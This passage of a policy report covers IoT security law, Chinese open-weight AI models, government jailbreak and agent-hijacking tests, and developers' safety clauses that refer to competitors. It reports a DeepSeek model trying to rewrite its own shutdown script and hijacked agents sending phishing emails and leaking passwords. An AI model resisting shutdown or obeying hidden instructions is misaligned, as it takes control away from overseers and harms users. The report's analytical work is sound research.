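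The government is also trying to regulate online marketplaces. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gave ministers powers to set safety duties for them, and a consultation on the next reforms opened in March 2026. OPSS already presses Amazon, AliExpress, TikTok Shop and others to remove unsafe products, though most of the removals it describes were of baby products.

### Singapore's labels and the European rules

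Australia has copied Britain's rules and applies them to devices made from 4 March 2026. Other governments have taken different approaches.

| Rules | Main duties | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's product security law | No shared default passwords, a way to report flaws, a published support date | In force since April 2024 |
| Singapore's labels | One to four levels, from basic password and update rules to laboratory testing | Voluntary, except that Wi-Fi routers must reach the first level |
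| EU radio-equipment rules | Wireless devices that connect to the internet must protect networks and personal data and guard against payment fraud | In force since August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design, and security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years | Reporting duties since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 |

Singapore's scheme, which began in 2020, comes closest to what the experiments tested, because buyers can compare two cameras by their number of stars. But a maker of insecure cameras can choose not to apply for a label, and buyers will probably assume that its product is average. Singapore avoided this problem for Wi-Fi routers by making the label's first level a legal minimum.

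The EU's radio-equipment rules cover more of a device's security than the British law does, but the evidence on enforcement is mostly about older requirements, such as limits on radio interference and the CE mark, a maker's declaration that its product meets EU rules. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), found 1,266 types of non-compliant equipment on sale online in 2025, down from 1,426 in 2024, and the platforms removed the listings. In Ireland, according to ComReg's *Product Safety Unit Annual Report 2025*, 63% of the 10,318 products in customs inspections broke the rules, and 78% of those had no CE mark. Customs officers tend to pick suspicious parcels, so the share among all imports is probably lower. But a seller that omits even a printed mark is unlikely to have paid for secure software.

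The Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting to the national authorities and the EU's cybersecurity agency, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, nearly all hardware and software with digital elements must meet the full requirements to be sold in the EU, though medical devices, cars, aircraft and ships have their own rules. Unlike the British law, the Act sets a minimum support period, which is five years unless the maker expects people to use the product for less time.

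The details could still weaken the duty to provide a contact for security reports. Panesar and colleagues examined a draft technical standard for handling flaws and found that an ordinary customer-service address would satisfy the duty. In their experience, this has been disastrous for researchers.

The Act also puts pressure on suppliers, which matters most for resold hardware. A small brand can write its own policy, but it can't provide five years of updates for a camera if someone else owns the software. It has to get the updates from the factory, switch to another factory or stop selling the camera in Europe. Few suppliers seem ready. Companies told the security firm ONEKEY that only about 18% of their suppliers had fully adapted to the Act, and well over 60% expected new or updated products to take longer to develop. If many small brands withdraw, the average security of cameras on sale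 in Europe could rise even if no factory improves its design.

The yearly survey offers one way to separate these effects. Its researchers publish the full list of makers, so anyone can follow the same companies through December 2027 and count those that adopt a policy separately from those that leave the market. Brands that sell only in the United States would be a better comparison group than global ones. To measure security itself, testers would need to buy the same factory's cameras under several names, as Consumer Reports in effect did with Eken's doorbells, and do so before and after the deadline.

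## Open-weight AI models after Chinese developers took the lead

Eken's doorbells reached buyers under a dozen brand names, and AI models can spread in a similar way. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product. Meta made the leading open-weight models until Chinese developers overtook it in 2025 and 2026. American companies such as Airbnb now use the Chinese models.

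Cheaper Chinese models seem to have taken over Meta's customers, as the claim requires, but Meta's lead was in capability and popularity. The little evidence on the safety of its models suggests that they were nearly as easy to misuse as the ones that replaced them. The first Chinese models to become popular had very weak safeguards, though at least one later model did better in some tests. Even so, the danger has probably grown, because the models have become much better at hacking and nobody can take back a published model.

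### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers trains it to refuse harmful requests, and can also filter what users send and receive, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. When it finds a weakness, it can change the model for everyone at once or withdraw it.

Publishing a model's weights permanently removes most safeguards, as the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Filters and monitoring work only while the developer controls access. Refusal training stays in the published model, but people who have the weights can often reverse it. According to a joint report by two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a powerful model from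 the Chinese company Z.ai.

Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's guardrails, which don't come with the downloaded weights. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the guardrails and in 12% with them, a reduction of about 70%, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

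Like router makers, developers of open-weight models can't force people to install updates. But a router's owner has good reason to want the fix, while someone who wants an AI model's help with a crime wants the safeguard gone and can keep using the old version after the developer publishes a safer one.

Other safeguards protect the user. An AI agent that reads email can follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a message, which testers call *agent hijacking*. A company that runs such an agent has no reason to remove its defences against hijacking and might pay for better ones. The same company gains little from a model that refuses to help strangers break the law. Competition for customers should therefore give developers more reason to prevent hijacking than to prevent misuse. It likewise gives camera makers little reason to stop attacks on other people's websites.

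### From Llama to DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot

Meta released its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023 and Llama 2 for commercial use that July. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, included one of the strongest downloadable models of its time. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and disappointed many developers. A year later, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first of a new line of models. Meta kept the model's weights private, though it said it hoped to publish those of later versions.

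Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models before Meta left. DeepSeek published R1, a capable reasoning model, in January 2025, three months before Llama 4. Observers have since repeatedly predicted that Beijing would force its developers to close their models, but Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases have continued.

The best record of who led in capability comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US standards agency NIST. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found it an advance on earlier open-weight models. But on one of two hacking benchmarks, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks, while OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss solved 49.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking also had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month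 as gpt-oss had in its own first month. By June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

The change of leader took well over a year, much like Apple's slow withdrawal from routers, so there is no single date to use for a before-and-after test. Meta also stayed in the AI business but gave up its lead among downloadable models.

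The limited evidence on Llama's safety is unfavorable. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco tried to bypass the safeguards of several models using the same 50 harmful requests. The largest Llama 3.1 model complied with 96% of them, DeepSeek's R1 with 100%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which ran only on OpenAI's servers, with 26%. The gap between Llama and DeepSeek is two requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. Llama's protections were also cheap to remove. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 altering the largest Llama 2 chat model, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

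By these figures, switching from Llama to DeepSeek barely reduced resistance to misuse. The hosted models were safer, and their makers have not left the market.

Among the downloadable models, gpt-oss is a better candidate for the safety leader. CAISI compared it and three other American models with DeepSeek's in 2025. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar requests in 95 to 100% of tests that used public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), while the American models did so in 5 to 12%. If that range covers gpt-oss, an open-weight model can resist such prompts far better than DeepSeek's did, so openness alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's result. But OpenAI can't stop anyone from altering gpt-oss either.

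### What the government testers found

CAISI and UK AISI have published results for five of the main Chinese releases, but they did not run the same tests on each. The date beside each model is the month its main report came out. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, so the results in that row come from tests published in July.

| Model | Compliance with malicious requests | Agent hijacking | Help with developing exploits |
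|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (September 2025) | 94% with a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models | 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow an attacker | Safeguards not tested |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Not tested | Not tested | Safeguards not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Appeared less resistant to jailbreaks than GLM-5.2 (CAISI, July 2026) | Appeared less resistant than GLM-5.2 (CAISI, July 2026) | A few refusals, which did not hold (UK AISI, July 2026) |
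| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Low, with or without a jailbreak | Never hijacked by publicly known attacks | Never refused in 10 tasks |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Not tested | Not tested | Safeguards did not prevent it |

An *exploit* is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Security staff write exploits to test their own systems, so a request to write one isn't necessarily malicious.

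The DeepSeek results come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), which covered three DeepSeek models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents based on these models sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. The factor of 12 is an average for R1-0528, the most secure of the three.

DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025 and V3.1 about three months later, and the newer model was no safer and perhaps slightly less safe. That is the direction the claim predicts. But a model that already complies with 94% of malicious requests can get only 6 points worse. The router makers that protected almost none of their programs had similarly little room to decline. Two models that the company trained differently are also too few to establish a trend.

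CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on both safeguards and hijacking, alongside DeepSeek V4 and another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for hacking help that clearly stated a malicious purpose. It kept refusing when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks against it, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

In the hijacking test, the model worked in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendars and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for better attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models in the test but not as long as the American closed ones.

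GLM-5.2's safeguards were much weaker when nobody stated a bad intention. CAISI asked it to develop exploits in 10 tasks, each up to 300 messages long, and it never refused. This is a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese ones.

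These results fit the idea that competition rewards protection against hijacking more than protection against misuse. A company that builds an agent on GLM-5.2 benefits from the model's improved resistance to hijacking, while the model's help with exploits mainly endangers other people. However, this evidence comes from only one model, which also got better at refusing openly malicious requests, an improvement customers had little reason to pay for.

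The evidence from Kimi K3 is more limited. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, and the two institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The assessment appeared on 23 July, before the planned publication of the weights, so the testers were probably using a hosted version. If so, Moonshot's service had no effective filter against this kind of work even while the company controlled access.

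### Why the results don't form a trend

The relevant comparison for the claim is between one company's earlier and later models on the same test. Most rows in the table come from different sets of tests, and three companies made the five models, so the apparent improvement in safeguards from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2 and the weakening with Kimi K3 may not reflect a real trend.

Even a benchmark with the same name can give different results. In its report of 8 July 2026, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in building exploits. The same model scored 24% in CAISI's joint assessment with UK AISI two weeks later. The 2.6-point difference came from changes in the testing alone, though it is small next to the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which scored 32%.

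The jailbreak tests differ more. In 2025, CAISI reported the result of one common technique. In July 2026, it used the most effective of 30 techniques for each model. That is a harder test, so GLM-5.2's low compliance is more impressive than it looks in the table. But a developer can train its model to resist well-known jailbreaks, and the model may still be weak against new ones.

The comparison with American models is also uneven. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as a downloader would run them, with no added filters, but tested the American closed models with the filters the public gets. This is a fair comparison of what a criminal can use, but not of how well each company trained its model. Z.ai's own service might do better than the downloaded GLM-5.2, as DeepSeek's did with guardrails in Concordia AI's test.

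Published open-weight models remain available, so researchers could now run Llama 3.1, gpt-oss and every DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi release through the same private set of tests. They couldn't do that with old versions of a hosted model that its maker has withdrawn.

### GLM-5.3 and other testers

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics told them that such measures are hard to enforce once other people can alter the model.

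Tests after the release supported the critics. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts in simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, published the paper, so an independent test would be more convincing. The finding that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable has more support, since Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI also called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

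Comparing this result with CAISI's July report can't establish that Z.ai's safeguards weakened between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, because the tests, attacks and testers were all different. A real decline is possible, since Z.ai had also trained the newer model to be better at security work, which may have made it more willing to help.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 separately. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model. The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in other tests, a different kind of safety problem that its users would notice.

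The testing company Gray Swan has started a series, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, that scores 54 models on how well they resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Unlike the government reports, the series could let anyone follow a developer from one release to the next on the same benchmark.

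Gray Swan also runs contests in which members of the public try to break anonymous models. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of the 24 models to break, and 11.4% succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Someone making ten independent attempts would have about a 3% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra at least once and a 70% chance of breaking Nemotron. Nvidia is an American company that publishes its models' weights, so an open-weight model isn't safe just because it is American. Contest results are less suitable than the private benchmarks for tracking a trend, because the participants change and learn from one contest to the next.

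Chinese developers publish few safety results for individual models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing them. With so many models from nine companies, many were probably variants, for which a separate safety report would be less useful. Even so, outsiders usually can't compare a Chinese model with its predecessor using the developer's own figures.

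### What American companies do

The House committees examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies use Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026), Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The article also reports that DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

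Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so one cannot use sales figures to calculate the average safety of what buyers use, as one could for phones or routers. The committees say that much of the use is hard to track, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside another product.

The companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. The price advantage is large in some tests but absent in others. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 in computing with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In 2025, however, CAISI found an American model that cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. CAISI (2026) later found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more than a comparable OpenAI model, depending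 on the task.

The risk of harm to outsiders hardly affects such decisions. Airbnb doesn't need its assistant to refuse requests for malware, since guests rarely make them and Airbnb can add its own filters. Hijacking, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it reads, is a more practical worry. Suppose eight of a company's 80,000 daily exchanges contain hidden instructions. A model that obeys 1% of them would be hijacked about once every 12 days, and one that obeys 12% nearly once a day. Nobody has published such rates for Airbnb's models, but a difference of this size would give a large company a reason to test a model before switching to it.

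The committees acknowledge that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. They worry more about dependence, and compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model it has built into a larger system would take up to six months. The report comes from the Republican chairmen of committees on homeland security and on China, who want Washington to support American models. Its choice of cases suits that aim, but the figures come from the companies.

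This evidence suggests a composition effect if companies are switching from hosted American models, which come with filters and monitoring, to downloaded Chinese ones. The committees' three cases don't show how often that happens. A company that used to run Llama and now runs Qwen has probably lost much less protection.

The committees conclude that no American alternative, including gpt-oss and Nemotron, matches the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility. An American replacement would address their worry about dependence on Beijing, but it would not solve the problem of misuse, because anyone could remove its safeguards too.

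### The case for open release

UK AISI lists several advantages of open models, some of which concern safety. Users can adapt a model to their needs and run it without sending data to its maker. The provider can't change it or switch it off. Researchers can also study the weights directly, which some safety work requires, including some of UK AISI's own.

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to open-source programmers and small security teams, Baptista and Chen report. It was responding to Anthropic's decision to give only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, which could build complete exploits by itself. The argument has some force, because small software vendors already struggle to keep up with reports of new flaws, and many can't afford the most expensive models or get access to restricted ones. Even Fasano and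 colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

Defenders of openness also say that critics should look at *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose a hosted model complies with 8% of malicious requests and an equally capable open model complies with 94%, as in CAISI's 2025 figures. The first such open model raises a criminal's chance of getting help by 86 percentage points. A second open model with the same abilities and safeguards adds almost nothing, because the criminal can already get the same help from the first.

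The argument is sound for the second model, but it can make a series of releases look harmless when the series as a whole is not. Each somewhat more capable open model adds some risk that no later release can remove. How much it adds depends on how far open models trail closed ones. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released earlier in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. During that gap, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before anyone can use similar abilities without safeguards.

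Some of the alarm may be excessive. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious result, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and GLM-5.3 overtook it within weeks. These simulations lack active defenders, so they overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

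There is at least one report of real harm. The House committees describe a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case doesn't show whether a closed model would have refused the same work, or whether an older open model would have been good enough.

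A Just Security article that favours restricting Chinese models calls their safeguards consistently weak, citing CAISI tests in which a DeepSeek model refused none of the hacking and scam requests. GLM-5.2's results are an exception, at least for openly malicious requests. The article's recommendation to gather more evidence on these models is more convincing than its judgement of their safeguards.

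### DeepSeek's new policy and Beijing's choice

Z.ai's two-week delay and a policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 suggest that taking the lead did not make the Chinese developers careless about releasing models. ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy as China's first risk policy for advanced AI written specifically for open-weight releases.

Under the policy, approval to offer a model online no longer implies approval to publish its weights. DeepSeek will compare each model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The result in any one area can trigger stricter conditions.

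| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Proof of a safety margin below critical thresholds, approval by the ethics committee |

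The tests without guardrails are the most useful part of the policy, because they measure the model that people will download. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases. However, the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. The standard procedure at L1 also depends on marginal risk, so a rival's release of a stronger open model can move a DeepSeek model into the easiest tier.

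The policy is only days old, and DeepSeek has yet to apply it to a major release, so it is evidence of intentions, like the longer update promises that phone makers made after LG left. DeepSeek's reasons are also unclear. Its greater prominence and Concordia AI's critical test, published about a week before the policy, may have contributed, but pressure from Beijing may have mattered as much.

In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for ensuring that AI remains secure and controllable. Webster argues that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. The House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, and that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under its own licence,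 according to TechInformed.

If the Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the market would lose its leaders in capability on a known date. Airbnb and DoorDash could keep running the copies they have, as LG phone owners could keep using their phones, but those copies would get no further improvements. Users who want weak safeguards would also keep their copies.

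## AI developers' safety policies that refer to competitors

Under its new policy, DeepSeek judges a model partly by what rivals have already released. Several American developers adopted similar provisions earlier. These let a leader lower its protections because a follower's are weaker, so safety can fall even if no company leaves the market.

A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what protections it will add when a model has them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Such comparisons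 are unusual, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may cut safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities, such as hacking, into High and Critical levels. OpenAI doesn't release a model with a High ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical ability requires safeguards during development as well. In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk. It covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but it must:

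- "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done;
- judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's;
- share information that supports this claim.

According to Williams and colleagues, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, allowed looser limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version had a broader clause, which remained in May 2025. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own protections because the extra risk it added would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own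 models, and press the American government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could act on a forecast of what a rival would do, and it did not promise in the clause to stay safer than that rival.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had no clause about competitors. In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but the framework still allows it to adjust the security around a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. This provision is narrower, and it is easier to justify because few people would steal a model if they could download one just as good.

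Meta's February 2025 framework classes a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose Meta and a rival both have models that could guide someone through the same attack. The attack could happen with either model alone, so neither meets the definition, even though withholding both would prevent the attack. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this test. Microsoft and Amazon use a vaguer test. They assess what a model adds to the tools already available, which for Microsoft include open-weight models.

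### Later versions

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but didn't mention the competitor clause. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it was still applying the framework's Critical level to its newest model. At the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still writing a framework for *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. No replacement for the 2025 text of the Preparedness Framework appears to have come out since, so the clause probably still applies.

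Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped its basic commitment to pause if its protections were not ready. The policy now only recommends the measures that Anthropic won't take alone. Version 3.4 also covers three scenarios for what competitors might do, so the protections that outsiders can expect now depend on competitors' behavior as well as on how dangerous Anthropic's models are.

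This is the clearest example of a developer weakening a written promise with its competitors in mind. Nothing that happened among makers of phones or routers fits as well with the worry that followers cause leaders to lower their safety standards. But weakening a promise doesn't show that any Claude model became less safe. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure may also do less harm by openly replacing it with a weaker one, because other people can then plan accordingly.

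### When a lone safeguard adds little

OpenAI and Anthropic both justify their clauses with the marginal-risk argument used by defenders of open-weight models, that a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues add a motive that appears in none of the frameworks: strict safeguards take time and money that a less careful rival saves.

The argument that a company's safeguards make no difference when a rival has none can be right. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. A well-known model blocks 90% of those who try it, and an equally capable but less-known rival blocks nobody. If all 100 know about the rival and switch to it, all of them get help whatever the well-known company does. If only 30 switch, those 30 get help from the rival and 7 of the other 70 get help from the well-known model, 37 people in all. If the well-known company then drops its safeguards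 because the rival has none, the total rises to 100. Even if 95 people switch, the safeguards still stop four or five.

So the argument depends on how people with bad intentions behave. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for the risk of misuse to stay the same:

| Condition | Why it may fail | Williams and colleagues' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actors know about the riskier model | Its dangerous abilities may not be public, and people may use a famous model instead | Questionable |
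| They can switch to it easily | An open model may need expensive hardware or technical skill | Questionable |
| Using both models together gives them no extra help | Each model may be good at a different part of the task | Unlikely to hold |

Easy switching is probably the most realistic of these conditions, since the brief accepts that switching costs are usually low. The condition about using models together is harder to meet because even equally capable models may have different strengths.

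Accidents are different, because the number of people who can get hurt grows with the number of users. If a rival with 10 million users drops a protection for people in a mental health crisis, a company with 500 million users can still protect its own users by keeping it. If the larger company drops it too, the number of unprotected users rises from 10 million to 510 million.

The argument is weakest for the risk that people lose control of a model. If careless developers' models each have an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is almost 2% with two models and about 9.6% with ten (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which would raise the combined risk further.

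A company must also judge its rival correctly. Williams and colleagues point out that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still unsure whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. A developer that can't be certain about its own model will know less about a competitor's, whose protections are partly secret. Competitive pressure also makes a company more likely to underestimate its rival's safeguards, because it wants a reason to relax its own.

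Legal liability also gives companies some reason for caution. A developer that identifies a danger, protects against it and then stops would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at several mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Some courts would hold every mine liable, although no single mine could have prevented the illness by taking precautions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let developers justify weaker security by pointing to open models, but it is unclear whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

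### Two ways for standards to erode

Williams and colleagues describe two ways such clauses could lower standards even if every company judged its rivals correctly. One is a race to the bottom, in which one developer's poor safeguards lead the others to suddenly weaken theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits the damage only slightly. If three equally popular developers score 90, 80 and 40 for safety, the better two may each fall to 41. The lowest score stays at 40, while the average drops from 70 to about 41.

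The safety floor can fall if companies underestimate each other's safety. Suppose two developers score 90 and 80 on safety, and each may drop to one point above the other. If both judge correctly, the safer one can fall to 81, and then neither can drop further. If each thinks the other is 10 points worse than it is, the safer one sees an 80 as a 70 and falls to 71. The other sees that 71 as a 61 and falls to 62. Their next moves take them to 53 and 44, and each drop looks permissible to the company making it.

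The condition about sharing information matters most here. If the first company published accurate evidence when it reached 71, the other could fall no lower than 72, and the decline would stop.

Risk can also rise more slowly, without any company making a mistake. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company judges correctly that its own change adds little, but the changes accumulate. If ten companies in succession each raise the total risk by 2%, it rises by 22% (1.02<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.22), and after 35 such steps it doubles. Each company sees a rise of only 2% because it measures its change from the level left by the previous company.

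A fixed baseline would solve this. If the industry had agreed to let risk rise no more than 10% above its 2023 level, the first four steps would raise it by a total of 8.2% and the fifth would break the limit. But a fixed baseline goes out of date. Developers would have to keep guarding abilities that anyone could get from a free model, which is the waste the clauses are meant to avoid. A regulator could openly update the baseline every year or two, but a company that updates its own baseline has an interest in the result.

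### When rivals slow down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study whether competing firms can restrain themselves without policy clauses about competitors or government involvement. Their model assumes that safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, slower than firms can develop AI. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge, both firms face some risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

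In a simple case of the model, suppose each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 4% if both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever they are ahead of safety knowledge, racing together is more profitable as long as that risk is below about 6%, the difference between the two growth rates. A 5% yearly chance of disaster would not make it profitable to slow down. The firms count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms cared about that harm.

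In Fudenberg and Koh's full model, only racing is stable when the risk is low and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A competitor clause could help in this middle range. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of everyone racing later can persuade firms to hold back now, and a company makes that kind of threat when it publicly warns that it will loosen its standards if others do. However, the threat works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. The paper also finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds.

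In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that the risk of disaster comes only from developing the technology, so firms that stop are safe and keep the profits from what they have built. When each firm has little confidence that the other is rational, they race until disaster happens. When that confidence is high, two rational firms almost never race forever.

Neither model includes a safest firm that lowers its standard to match a careless one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closer by asking what one company achieves if it holds back alone. Three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. They share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. In the main example, they race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75%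 chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from another group's scenario, so the difference between the two outcomes matters more than the exact percentages.

If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only partway, and most of the benefit is lost. This supports Anthropic's reluctance to pause alone, but it does not support the idea that restraint is useless. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing on safety, up from 5%, would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%.

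In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the industry's total risk at a given level of research doesn't depend on how many there are. A leader's exit would then slow the survivors, contrary to the claim. If every lab adds its own risk instead, survivors may race harder after an exit, but the total risk still falls in the cases Gan calculates. All the labs in the model are equally careful, so it doesn't cover the exit of the most careful one.

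### OpenAI's escaped models

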